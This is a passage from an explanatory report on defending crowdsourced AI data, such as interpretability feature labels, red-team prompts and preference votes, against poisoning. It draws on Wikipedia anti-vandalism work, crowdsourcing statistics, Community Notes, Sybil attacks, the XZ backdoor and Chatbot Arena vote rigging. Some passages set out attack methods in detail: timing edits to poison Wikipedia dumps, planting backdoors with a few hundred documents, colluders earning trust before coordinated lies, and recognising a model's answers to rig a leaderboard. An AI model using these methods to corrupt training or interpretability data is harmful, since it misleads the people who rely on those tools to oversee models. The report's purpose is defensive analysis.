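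Bots also stop working. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) describes four ClueBot NG outages in the first half of 2011, each lasting days or weeks. When the foundation began comparing such bots with its own program, Automoderator, in early 2026, the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025.

That comparison, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator*, counts a revert as an error if somebody other than the original author later undid it. It gives an error rate of 6.2 per cent for the bot on Simple English Wikipedia and 1.7 per cent for bot reverts on Romanian Wikipedia. The Simple English figure is uncertain because the other results imply that the bot made only about 32 reverts in the week studied, of which about two were errors.

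Automoderator would have made about 580 reverts in the same week, out of 4,508 edits, while everyone on the site together had made only 509. Staff had expected about 1 per cent of Automoderator's reverts to be wrong at that setting, but they had based the estimate on Indonesian Wikipedia and concluded that it probably did not hold for Simple English. People running a collection of feature labels couldn't reuse Wikipedia's thresholds either.

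### Revert-risk scores

Other programs only estimate which edits people should look at. The older system, ORES, relied partly on lists of bad words and was biased against unregistered users. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, built a more accurate model for 47 languages. It scores an edit in three steps:

1. A program compares the page before and after the edit and lists the text that the editor inserted, removed or changed.
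2. Language models estimate from each piece of text, and from the page's title, how likely people are to revert the edit.
3. A final classifier combines these estimates with details such as the size of the edit and, in some versions, information about the editor. It returns a probability that somebody will revert the edit.

The model was trained on past reverts, so it predicts which edits patrollers would notice and revert. A false date that nobody noticed in 2022 counted as a good edit in the training data. Trokhymovych and colleagues also left out edits that create new pages, so the model wasn't designed to catch an invented article. English Wikipedia's volunteers review new articles through a separate system.

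The model's usefulness varies widely by language. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives results for edits made since August 2024, at a threshold set so the model flagged about 15 per cent of unreverted edits. The percentages below come from its raw counts.

| Wikipedia | Share of reverted edits that the model flagged | Share of flagged edits that people had reverted |
|---|---|---|
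| Lithuanian | 97.3% | 23.5% |
| German | 80.1% | 18.2% |
| Urdu | 79.9% | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 55.7% | 9.2% |
| Malay | 30.3% | 14.3% |

On Urdu Wikipedia, people had reverted only about 0.2 per cent of edits, so nearly all the edits the model flagged had not been reverted. Even on German Wikipedia, the same was true of more than four in five flagged edits. Scores like these can help reviewers decide which edits to check first, but at this threshold they are far too unreliable to use for reverting edits automatically.

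### Patrollers and administrators

The railway station's false date would probably reach human reviewers uncorrected. Patrollers read a running list of recent changes, and editors keep watchlists of pages they care about. Someone with the station on their watchlist might know the right date or check it. If nobody does, the error stays until a reader notices it.

English Wikipedia averaged about 7.6 billion page views and 4.5 million human edits a month in 2025, or roughly 1,700 views per edit. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined 18 months of its edits from 2021 and 2022 and found that about half of all reversions came within five minutes of the edit, 68 per cent within an hour and 90 per cent within a day. These percentages exclude damage that nobody reverted.

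Patrolling is uneven. Wikimedia Foundation staff found that 68 per cent of Swedish Wikipedia's edits from October 2024 remained unreviewed, though most looked low-risk. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[WE1.5.3] Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* also reports a noticeable share of unreviewed edits with high risk scores on the German and Polish sites.

Better software may have done little to help Wikipedia correct plausible errors. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeats a small study of how well Wikipedia corrects false claims. Magnus calls the original method crude and the new results "surprisingly similar".

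Once somebody finds the false date, they can fix it in seconds because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of the page. If the vandal returns, an administrator can block the account or protect the page so that only established accounts can edit it. Some language editions show readers an edit only after a reviewer has approved it, and English Wikipedia does this on selected pages. A few trusted volunteers can compare private connection data, such as IP addresses, to investigate whether one person controls several accounts.

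All these measures need people. English Wikipedia has just over 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011, and Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* notes that some are inactive.

### Hoaxes that last

In July 2008 a 17-year-old student invented a nickname for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article as a private joke. The claim that coatis were also called "Brazilian aardvarks" stayed there for six years. According to Wikipedia's own account, it spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and a few books from university presses. Wikipedia's article later cited one of those newspapers as a source, so a volunteer who checked the citation would have found apparent support for the claim.

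Most known hoaxes last for much less time. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (Elebiary and Ciampaglia, 2023) summarises a 2016 study in which editors had caught 92 per cent of hoaxes within a day, while 1 per cent had lasted more than a year. About one in eight of the hoaxes that survived the first day therefore lasted more than a year, and the study found that the longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to remain undetected.

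The true picture is probably worse, since researchers can study only the hoaxes that somebody found. On average, these hoaxes had fewer readers and fewer links to other Wikipedia pages than real articles did.

Testing whether hoaxes can be detected from their text is too easy if they are compared with random articles, just as random comparisons make tests of feature labels too easy. An article about an invented beetle may look odd beside one about a prime minister but ordinary among 100 articles about obscure beetles. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) therefore compares 311 proven hoax articles with about 30,000 real ones on similar subjects, such as newly discovered species.

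### Reverted edits that survive in copies

Quickly correcting an article on the live site may not protect a model trained on Wikipedia, because developers generally use periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, known as dumps or snapshots. If an article contains a false statement when it is copied, the statement stays in that copy even after an editor corrects the page.

Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit this because the timing was predictable. Copying English Wikipedia took nearly a day, and the programs went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict when a program would reach a particular article to within about half an hour. From these predictions and the repair times, they estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits into 6.5 per cent of the articles in a copy.

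The same calculation for 35 other languages showed that 22 were easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, partly because copying smaller sites is quicker and more predictable.

The researchers made no edits themselves, and their estimate ignores blocks and limits on editing speed, which they expected to stop an attack on that scale. But a poisoner needs far fewer articles, as Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. If 6.5 per cent of bad edits survived, getting 250 into one copy would take about 3,800 edits, which administrators would probably notice. Someone falsifying one particular article would need far fewer edits and could try again at the next copy.

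The researchers proposed two defences:

- The site could copy articles in a random order over a longer period. They estimated that spreading the work over 24 hours would protect about 90 per cent of articles, based on an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism.
- The site could make a copy, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime before releasing it. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent, leaving a fifth as many in the copy.

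The second defence needs a rule about whose corrections count. Otherwise, an attacker could delete true statements during the wait, and those deletions would be applied to the copy. Neither defence helps much with a falsehood like the coati's nickname, which would have appeared in every copy for six years. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their paper.

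### Rules on machine-written text

Since 2025, Wikipedia's volunteers have also had to deal with large amounts of fluent text from language models. That year, English Wikipedia let administrators quickly delete some machine-written articles. One person quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that a site needs a quick way to delete bogus content if people can produce it quickly.

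German Wikipedia went further in February 2026, when its editors voted 208 to 108 to ban text created or edited with language models from both articles and discussion pages, as The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports. On 20 March, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Its policy says that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The policy makes exceptions for copy-editing and for translating articles from other language editions.

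Volunteers can't enforce Wikipedia's rules on AI-generated text by style alone, because some people write like language models. The English Wikipedia policy requires further evidence before anyone punishes an editor. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the policy's advice to consider the editor's recent work and whether the text follows the content policies. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough for quick deletion either.

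Volunteers therefore have to read the sources. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes a machine-written passage in an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited real publications in German and French, but neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different organism. A reader who checked only that the publications existed would have missed this. One volunteer has built an AI tool that compares claims with their sources, but it makes mistakes.

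Label collections can't adopt such a ban, because language models wrote most of their labels. Wiki Education, which helps students and others write for Wikipedia, offers a more useful principle. It ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through a detector, which flagged 178 as machine-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* explains that Wiki Education's staff didn't consider such text a problem in itself, provided it was accurate.

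### What a label collection could copy

A page history would be the easiest defence to copy and probably the most valuable. If a site kept every version of a label with its author and date, a maintainer who found one false label could review the same account's other contributions and undo them together. 林 reports that English Wikipedia's cleanup guide recommends a similar search, starting with an editor's other recent additions. The history would also preserve evidence that a bulk relabelling might otherwise erase. Publishing it with each export would let laboratories correct their copies.

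Delayed export also carries over, but waiting a day would achieve little by itself. The delay works on Wikipedia because patrollers and readers look at pages in the meantime. If a site with 50 million labels received a million page views a month, spread evenly, each label would be viewed about once every four years. The site should hold each label back until somebody has tested it, however long that takes.

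An attacker who falsifies a label has much less need to time the change than someone who vandalises Wikipedia. The false date at the railway station might last an hour, so the copying program would have to run within that hour to capture it. A dull false label on a feature nobody looks at could stay in place through every export, much as the coati's nickname did. The label also has no internal links that might lead a reader to it.

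Filters could limit how many labels an account adds and reject exact copies, as Neuronpedia did when it was a game. They couldn't detect that "formal business writing" is a false label for one feature, because the phrase is a good label for some other feature. A revert-risk model given only the label would have the same problem. It would also have little training data, since Neuronpedia's players wrote just over 10,000 labels in total, while the German results alone include about 135,000 reverted edits.

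Wikidata, a companion to Wikipedia that stores facts as short database entries, is the wiki most similar to a collection of openly contributed labels. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) presents a vandalism detector for Wikidata that converts edits into text for a language model. The detector's developers warn that publishing their code and data could help people design edits that it misses. Anyone who published a detector for false labels would take the same risk.

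False positives would also be a bigger problem. Suppose a detector performed as well on labels as the revert-risk model does on German Wikipedia, and 100 of 50 million labels were false. It would flag about 80 of the false ones, along with 7.5 million honest ones. Even with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it would flag 500,000 honest labels.

Page protection could help if maintainers knew which features to protect. They might require a second person to approve any change to the label of a feature connected with deception. But they would have to choose those features by what activates them, since an attacker might already have changed the labels.

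### Checking a label without a source

Someone who doubts the railway station's opening date can look for a newspaper from 1887. A feature label has no published source, so the evidence for it has to come from the model. If a site displays text that activates the feature, a volunteer can compare the label with that text in a few minutes. But if the contributor also supplied the text, the volunteer may have to run the model to check that the text does activate the feature. Many people who could check a newspaper don't have the hardware or skill to run the model.

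But labels have an advantage that may outweigh this. A program can test a label against the model even if no person has ever looked at the feature, and repeat the test whenever somebody changes the label. A program checking when a station opened can only compare the claim with what people have written, and those sources may themselves have taken it from Wikipedia, as happened with the coati's nickname.

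Tests could therefore make up for the lack of patrollers. A label site could run a quick test on every new label before publishing it, and save harder tests and human reviewers for features whose activity suggests a safety risk. The site would have to run the tests itself and include hard negatives in them.

Red-team datasets share part of this advantage. If a contributor reports that a prompt made a particular model give a harmful answer, a maintainer can rerun the prompt several times, provided the model is still available. Failing to reproduce the result would not prove dishonesty, since models can give different answers to the same prompt. Someone would still have to judge whether the new answers were harmful.

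Preference labels are the hardest to correct with a wiki's methods. If a rater says they preferred the second answer, no source or test could prove them wrong. Reverting unusual votes would silence raters who honestly hold minority views. A maintainer can still keep a history, delay publication and remove every vote from an account that turns out to be dishonest, but they would usually have to detect the dishonesty from the account's behaviour across many votes.

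## Can statistics separate honest contributors from malicious ones?

Statistical methods can identify contributors who lie often, and they can sometimes recover good data even when most raters are malicious. They are much weaker against a small group whose members answer almost every item honestly and coordinate their lies on a few chosen items. Assigning items at random and adding some trusted ratings helps more than improving how votes are counted. Feature labels are hard to protect this way because most have too few ratings to analyse.

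### Majority voting

Suppose seven people judge whether a prompt is harmful. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, trace this idea to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a group of competent, independent judges becomes more reliable as it grows.

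If three of the seven raters collude on a false answer, they need only one more vote to win, so the majority is right only if all four honest raters are right. That happens 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), whereas a single honest rater is right 80 per cent of the time.

Some sports discard the highest and lowest judges' scores before averaging the rest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, studied this rule for a single yes-or-no question where up to k of the experts may be malicious. They proved that dropping the k highest and k lowest reports is the best rule for limiting the worst-case absolute error, provided the malicious share is small enough.

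For the seven raters, the rule drops three votes from each end and leaves one, which always matches the majority, so the group is still right 41 per cent of the time. Trimming helps more when raters give scores. If the honest raters score a feature label 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10 and the three colluders give it 0, the average falls to 4.6, but the trimmed score is 7.

### Estimating who is accurate

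Majority voting ignores what raters have done on other items. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, uses this history to estimate each rater's accuracy and the true answers together. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, describe the model behind it, in which each rater has a table of probabilities for giving each answer when a particular answer is true. A typical version works as follows:

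1. Take the majority answer to each item as provisionally true.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional ones and fill in that rater's table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate how likely each possible answer is for each item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose a cautious rater marks 90 per cent of harmful prompts as harmful, but also 30 per cent of safe ones. A "harmful" vote from this rater multiplies the odds that the prompt is harmful by 0.9/0.3, or 3. A "safe" vote multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.7/0.1, or 7. The method therefore gives more weight to this rater's "safe" votes.

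If a rater is equally accurate on both kinds of item, one number is enough. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, give the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p. With two possible answers, it is the log-odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 80 per cent of the time has a weight of 1.39, and one who guesses has a weight of 0. A consistent liar who is right only 15 per cent of the time has a weight of −1.73, so their vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer and is as informative as the vote of an honest rater who is right 85 per cent of the time. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) used this effect to make a crowd more accurate by identifying its malicious members.

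In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) compared several ways of counting votes in a simulation. Ordinary workers were right about 60 per cent of the time on average, experts 85 per cent and adversaries 15 per cent. Majority voting gave the right answer to 71 per cent of questions. Weighting workers by how often they had agreed with the consensus raised this to 78 per cent, and probabilistic methods did better still. But these adversaries were easy to discount because they lied on nearly every question.

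### Camouflage

A careful group would build up a good record first. Suppose the three colluders answer honestly on other items and earn an estimated accuracy of 95 per cent. Each then has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, for a total of 8.8. The four honest raters have a weight of 1.39 each, for a total of 5.5. The colluders therefore outvote them on the target item, even if all four honest raters are right.

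With majority voting, the honest raters would have won 41 per cent of the time, so the more sophisticated method has made the attack more reliable. An estimated accuracy of about 87 per cent, rather than 95, would be enough for the colluders to outvote all four honest raters.

The accuracy estimates can also reinforce false labels. Dawid–Skene measures each contributor's accuracy against answers it has inferred from the same votes. If colluders get a false label accepted, it counts as a correct answer for them and a mistake for everyone who voted against it.

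The weights fail because the model assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout. Kurve and colleagues described a "crafty" adversary who answers easy tasks correctly and lies only on harder ones, but they tested only a simpler kind. A maintainer could estimate each rater's accuracy separately for each subject, so that honest work on recipes would not give a rater influence over labels about computer intrusion. Judging raters this way would require enough reliable answers on the sensitive subject.

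### Raters who agree too often

Colluders share their false answers, so they may agree with one another more often than independent raters of the same accuracy would. Two independent raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time agree on 68 per cent of yes-or-no items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two raters who agree on 95 per cent of items are either much more accurate or not independent.

Ma and Olshevsky used these agreement rates to estimate raters' skill. For questions with two possible answers, they define skill as 2p − 1, where p is the rater's accuracy, so a rater with 80 per cent accuracy has a skill of 0.6. If two honest raters agree at rate A, then 2A − 1 should equal the product of their skills. At 68 per cent agreement, that product is 0.36. If one rater's skill is known to be 0.6, dividing 0.36 by 0.6 gives the other's skill, which is also 0.6.

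Comparing a rater with many others gives many such estimates, but those from comparisons with colluders can be very wrong. The method discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats this for every rater until the skill estimates stop changing. Ma and Olshevsky proved that the method can tolerate a moderate share of adversaries if the maintainer assigns tasks at random. That share falls very slowly as the crowd grows, and their formula gives about 16 per cent for a crowd of 10 billion people.

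They also tested the method on 17 real datasets by replacing randomly chosen workers with simulated adversaries. It did best of the methods compared on 16 of them, and on some large datasets it coped when about half the workers were replaced. It did not do best on the other dataset because the ordinary workers there were unreliable. With no adversaries, simpler methods sometimes did better.

Traganitis and Giannakis developed a method that sorts raters into two groups by their patterns of agreement. The maintainer then decides which group is honest, either by assuming it is the larger one or by seeing which one contains a rater known to be trustworthy. In the main simulation, 60 raters each answered about a fifth of 5,000 questions, so each question had about 12 answers. The adversaries gave the same false answer to half the questions and the true answer to the rest.

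As the share of adversaries rose, the accuracy of Dawid–Skene fell quickly to about 50 per cent. Majority voting declined more slowly, and the new method did better than both. It needed only one known honest rater to keep working at most of the adversary levels tested, including some where adversaries outnumbered honest raters.

The results changed when the adversaries imitated honest raters' ordinary mistakes on questions they weren't attacking. Dawid–Skene remained accurate until about 20 per cent of raters were adversaries, then became the least accurate method tested. With adversaries fixed at 30 per cent, the new method could identify them if they falsified many answers, but if they falsified only a few, it put all the raters in one group and so found no adversaries.

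Overall agreement rates can miss colluders who coordinate on only a few items. As a rough calculation, suppose two colluders coordinate on 5 per cent of items and otherwise rate independently with 80 per cent accuracy. They agree on 69.6 per cent of items, compared with 68 per cent if they did not collude. With 100 items in common, the standard error of an agreement rate is about 4.7 percentage points, so the extra 1.6 points would be indistinguishable from chance. They would need about 3,400 items in common before the difference reached two standard errors. Someone who already suspected the right subject could find the pattern much sooner by looking only at items on that subject.

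### When most raters are malicious

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a manager can use a crowd's ratings to select the best items from a large collection, even when honest raters are a minority. The manager does this by personally rating a small number of items. The same approach could be used to select the most accurate feature labels.

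They assume that at least a share α of raters is reliable. These raters make independent errors, and their average judgements put items in roughly the same order as the manager's. The other raters can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The manager assigns items at random, so attackers can't choose what they rate.

Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large cluster. If a fraction α of raters are reliable, at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. With 20 per cent reliable, there are at most five candidates. The manager can use their own ratings to choose which of these clusters to trust.

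Without those ratings, a malicious majority could defeat any method. Its members could copy the reliable raters' behaviour exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. Both groups would look equally consistent, so no one could tell from the votes which group's ratings described the real items.

If β is the share of items to select and ε is the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem requires approximately:

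ratings per rater ≥ C₁ / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

trusted ratings ≥ C₂ × ln(1/(α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Neither number grows with the size of the collection when there are as many raters as items. The method succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time if each rater does enough work.

The first requirement is far too demanding for volunteers. If 30 per cent of raters are reliable, half the items should be selected, the acceptable loss is 0.1 and both constants are 1, the manager would rate about 840 items and each contributor about 740,000. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the number for contributors is probably higher than necessary, while the number for the manager is close to the minimum. Their theorem is therefore more useful as evidence for the value of trusted ratings than as a plan for running a label site.

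The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selected items. If a manager selects 5,000 items with an acceptable loss of 0.01, the selection could include 50 worthless items in place of perfect ones. An attacker could hide five features and stay well within that limit.

### Paying people to agree

Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty when nobody knows the right answers. It pays each rater according to how their report relates to others' reports on the same item. Goyal and colleagues credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser with showing that a suitable payment can encourage truthful reports.

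The simplest version pays raters for matching a randomly chosen partner. Two honest raters with 80 per cent accuracy match 68 per cent of the time. But raters who all mark every prompt "safe" without reading it match every time, so this version pays them more than honest raters.

One correction takes how often two raters' answers match on the same prompt and subtracts how often they match on different prompts. If half the prompts are harmful, honest raters match 68% of the time on the same prompt and 50% on different prompts, so they score 18 points. People who always answer "safe" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

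Colluders can still score higher than they would by answering honestly. Suppose a group agrees to mark a prompt "harmful" whenever it has an even number of words. If half the prompts have an even number of words, two colluders score 100 − 50, or 50 points, when paired with each other, and zero on average when paired with an honest rater. In a group of seven with three colluders, each colluder is paired with another colluder one time in three, and so averages about 17 points. A colluder who switched to honest answers would average 12.

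Payments also matter little to someone whose main reward comes from getting a false label accepted. Guo and Kong point to two peer-prediction schemes for crowds that include both self-interested and malicious raters. One of them makes truth-telling close to the best strategy for the self-interested raters, but gives the malicious ones no reason to stop. Steinhardt and colleagues mention a similar problem in online courses, where students who grade one another may collude to raise their marks.

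### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors write short notes under misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the rule, which predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is one rater's generosity. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program works out from past ratings. The note's own score, i_n, is the approval that these terms don't explain. X displays a note if this score reaches 0.40.

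Suppose 90 people at f = 0.5 call a note helpful, and ten at f = −0.5 call it unhelpful. Its 90 per cent approval would have satisfied an earlier rule requiring 84 per cent. The new rule, in effect, draws a line through the ratings and takes its height at f = 0, midway between the two sides. That height is 0.5. Subtracting μ and a typical i_u, each about 0.17, leaves a score of 0.16, which is too low for X to display the note. If the other ten had approved too, the score would have been 0.66. These figures leave out a penalty that pulls scores towards zero.

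An attacker can imitate this kind of agreement. If ten accounts whose histories place them at −0.5 call the note helpful, approval on that side rises to ten out of 20. The line's height in the middle rises to 0.75 and the score rises to 0.41, just enough for the note to be displayed. Ten extra votes from the other side would not have changed either number.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, simulated this attack using X's published ratings and code. They had 100 invented accounts rate 100 existing notes each, and the accounts reached positions across most of the range of viewpoints. Among recent notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent over the threshold. No note that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings.

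The simulation left out several of X's safeguards, including a check for accounts that repeatedly vote together. Four of the seven researchers worked on Community Notes, and the study led X to add another defence. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested, and it can withhold a note if this score differs too much from the original. If X asked a random 1 per cent of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. Attackers who can't choose which items to rate lose most of the advantage of camouflage.

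In later simulations, a few extra accounts could also make a large difference. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports tests that used a reconstruction of the main scoring program on notes still waiting for a decision. Up to five coordinated accounts with established viewpoints could get 4.0 per cent of these notes published, up to ten could get 18.3 per cent published, and up to 20 could get 66.5 per cent published.

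Raters may also be able to suppress good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public code on invented ratings. When about 20 per cent of raters marked down helpful notes with one political leaning, the system published none of those notes, while notes with the opposite leaning were unaffected. Between 5 and 19 per cent of raters were enough to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were.

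The code removes raters whose votes match the system's decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, Truong and colleagues simulated bad raters who marked down every helpful note without coordinating. The filter stopped working once they made up about 12 per cent of raters, because their votes had begun to change the decisions they were checked against.

Real ratings show some evidence of a similar problem. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examines notes that X displayed and later withdrew. These notes' scores rose substantially when the researchers left out later ratings from people with notably similar or dissimilar viewpoints. The researchers consider ideological voting a more plausible explanation than quality control, but people can vote this way without coordinating.

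Goyal and colleagues proposed giving more influence to raters whose votes track a note's quality after adjusting for their viewpoint. In tests on 45 million ratings, the method needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings than the standard one to reach the same accuracy. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks. The researchers claim protection only against naive attacks, because an attacker could gain extra influence by rating most notes accurately and then use it on a target, a tactic that also defeats Dawid–Skene weights.

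### What could work for feature labels

Wojcik and colleagues' original system scored only notes with at least five ratings, from raters who had each rated at least ten notes. To meet the same five-rating minimum, Neuronpedia's 50 million labels would need 250 million ratings. By January 2025, after four years, Community Notes had collected about 127 million ratings, and 88 per cent of its notes still needed more.

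If a label has only one vote, a maintainer has nothing to compare it with. If two votes disagree, the maintainer knows that somebody is wrong but not who. With three scores, the maintainer can discard the highest and lowest, which limits the damage from one dishonest rater but not from two. Methods based on agreement also need people to rate the same items, and volunteers choosing freely among millions of features would rarely overlap. Ma and Olshevsky warn that when people choose what to rate, as on review sites, even a few adversaries may be able to distort the results.

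The Community Notes rule is also a poor fit for feature labels because it relies on a lasting division between raters, such as political opinion. There is no obvious equivalent when raters judge whether "plural nouns" describes a feature. The program might instead divide strict raters from lenient ones, or people who like short labels from people who like long ones, and agreement across that divide would be weak evidence of accuracy. The rule is better suited to harm labels and preference labels on political subjects, but it would still require several ratings per item, and Arena's records have one vote each.

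A label site could concentrate its raters on a short list of important features, chosen by what activates them. Suppose the list has 1,000 features and the site randomly assigns seven of 100 volunteers to each, so that everyone rates 70. If five of the volunteers are colluding, about 0.2 per cent of the features, or two in total, will have three or more colluders among their raters. Random assignment also prevents the colluders from choosing which features those are, which they could do if volunteers picked their own.

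On this short list, any two volunteers would have only about four features in common, too few to reveal a suspicious pair, so the site would have to rely mainly on random assignment. Trusted staff could also rate some features, and the site could mix in gold items, whose correct answers are already known. Both checks would expose careless or consistently dishonest volunteers sooner than they would expose someone who lied about two features out of 70.

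If the site tests a label against the model, colluding accounts can't outvote the result. Votes are more useful for questions that an automatic score handles poorly, such as which of two labels with similar scores is clearer. If several seemingly trustworthy accounts support a label that fails the test, a maintainer has reason to check what else those accounts have supported.

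## What do reputation, identity checks and audits add?

Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, and reputation systems make an attacker do honest work before gaining influence. Neither stops someone who is willing to pay or wait. Audits can find a false label regardless of who wrote it, but if a large collection contains only a handful of false labels, random checks will almost always miss them. An audit works much better if it starts from texts that show the dangerous behaviour and examines every feature active on them.

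### Why one person can pose as many

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur, examines whether members of an open network can tell that two accounts belong to different people. A central authority can vouch for each identity, for example by checking passports. Without one, members can only require each account to pass a test that uses up something scarce, such as money or computing power.

Suppose each account has to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour. An attacker with 50 such computers can run 50 accounts. In general, someone with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pose as ρ members. This limit holds only if all the accounts solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another.

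Asking members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a site admits anyone whom three members recommend, an attacker who already has three accounts can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about coordination and equal resources.

A label site's operators could act as the authority, but few volunteers would send them a passport. Sites usually rely on another company's accounts instead, as Neuronpedia does with GitHub, Apple and Google. TTS Arena, which ranks programs that read text aloud, has a stricter rule. Its *Voting* says that voters need an account at least 30 days old on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This stops attackers from voting with accounts they create during an attack, but not with accounts they created a month ahead.

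A platform can also require a deposit. In *WorkerRep*, Bhatia and Dubey (2020) designed a crowdsourcing platform that charges each new user a deposit and bases the refund on the user's reputation when they leave. They preferred this to identity checks because they wanted to avoid a central authority. If the deposit were $5, for example, an attacker would need $5,000 to open 1,000 fake accounts, but would get much of it back if the accounts kept a good reputation.

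### How a reputation score works

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed one of the best-known reputation scores, EigenTrust, for file-sharing networks in 2003. It works as follows:

1. Each member counts their satisfactory dealings with every other member and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. A negative result counts as zero.
2. The program scales these numbers so that each member gives out one unit of trust in total.
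3. Each member's score is the trust they receive, weighted by the scores of the people who give it. The program recalculates the scores until they stop changing.
4. In every round, a fixed share of the trust goes back to members whom the operators trusted from the start.

In symbols, the score of member j is:

t_j = (1 − a) × Σ c_ij × t_i + a × p_j

Here c_ij is the share of member i's trust that goes to j, p_j is j's share of the operators' initial trust, and a is the share of trust that returns to the initially trusted members.

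Suppose a label site begins with one trusted maintainer, who divides their trust equally between two honest contributors, Ann and Ben. Both give all their trust to the maintainer. If a is 0.2, the maintainer scores 0.56, and Ann and Ben score 0.22 each. Two fake accounts that praise only each other score zero, because no one else trusts them.

One of the fake accounts then does some good work, and Ben moves half his trust to it. If that account gave its own trust to the maintainer, it would score 0.08. If it keeps exchanging praise with the other fake account, it scores 0.17, while Ann and Ben fall to 0.15. The second fake account scores 0.14, although no honest member has dealt with it. Starting from trusted members therefore stops fake accounts from building a reputation through mutual praise alone, but after one of them does a little honest work, the praise raises both their scores.

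EigenTrust gives a newcomer and a known liar the same score, zero. A contributor caught lying loses the reputation they had earned, but can register under a new name and be treated like any other newcomer. Bhatia and Dubey call this a re-entry attack. It is most attractive on sites where a bad reputation is worse than none. A site can make it less attractive by giving newcomers no influence, but then honest newcomers have to work for some time before their votes count.

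### Two years of useful work

An attacker can also earn a good reputation by doing useful work. In late 2021 an account called Jia Tan began sending useful changes to XZ Utils, a data-compression program included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained the program without pay. During 2022 several other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish new releases.

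Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could let its owner run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should. Nobody has publicly established who controlled the account.

A reputation score would have favoured Jia Tan, who had done more than two years of real work. An identity check might have deterred an individual, but an intelligence service could have put forward a real person who had real documents. Freund found the backdoor through the software's behaviour, without first suspecting its author.

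False feature labels would be harder to notice this way, since they don't slow anything down. An attacker would also need much less patience on a site where a new account can add a label on its first day. But as with Freund's discovery, the result of testing a label against the model doesn't depend on who wrote the label.

### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena) ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula used in reward models. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes for that model whenever the program recognises it and otherwise doesn't vote.

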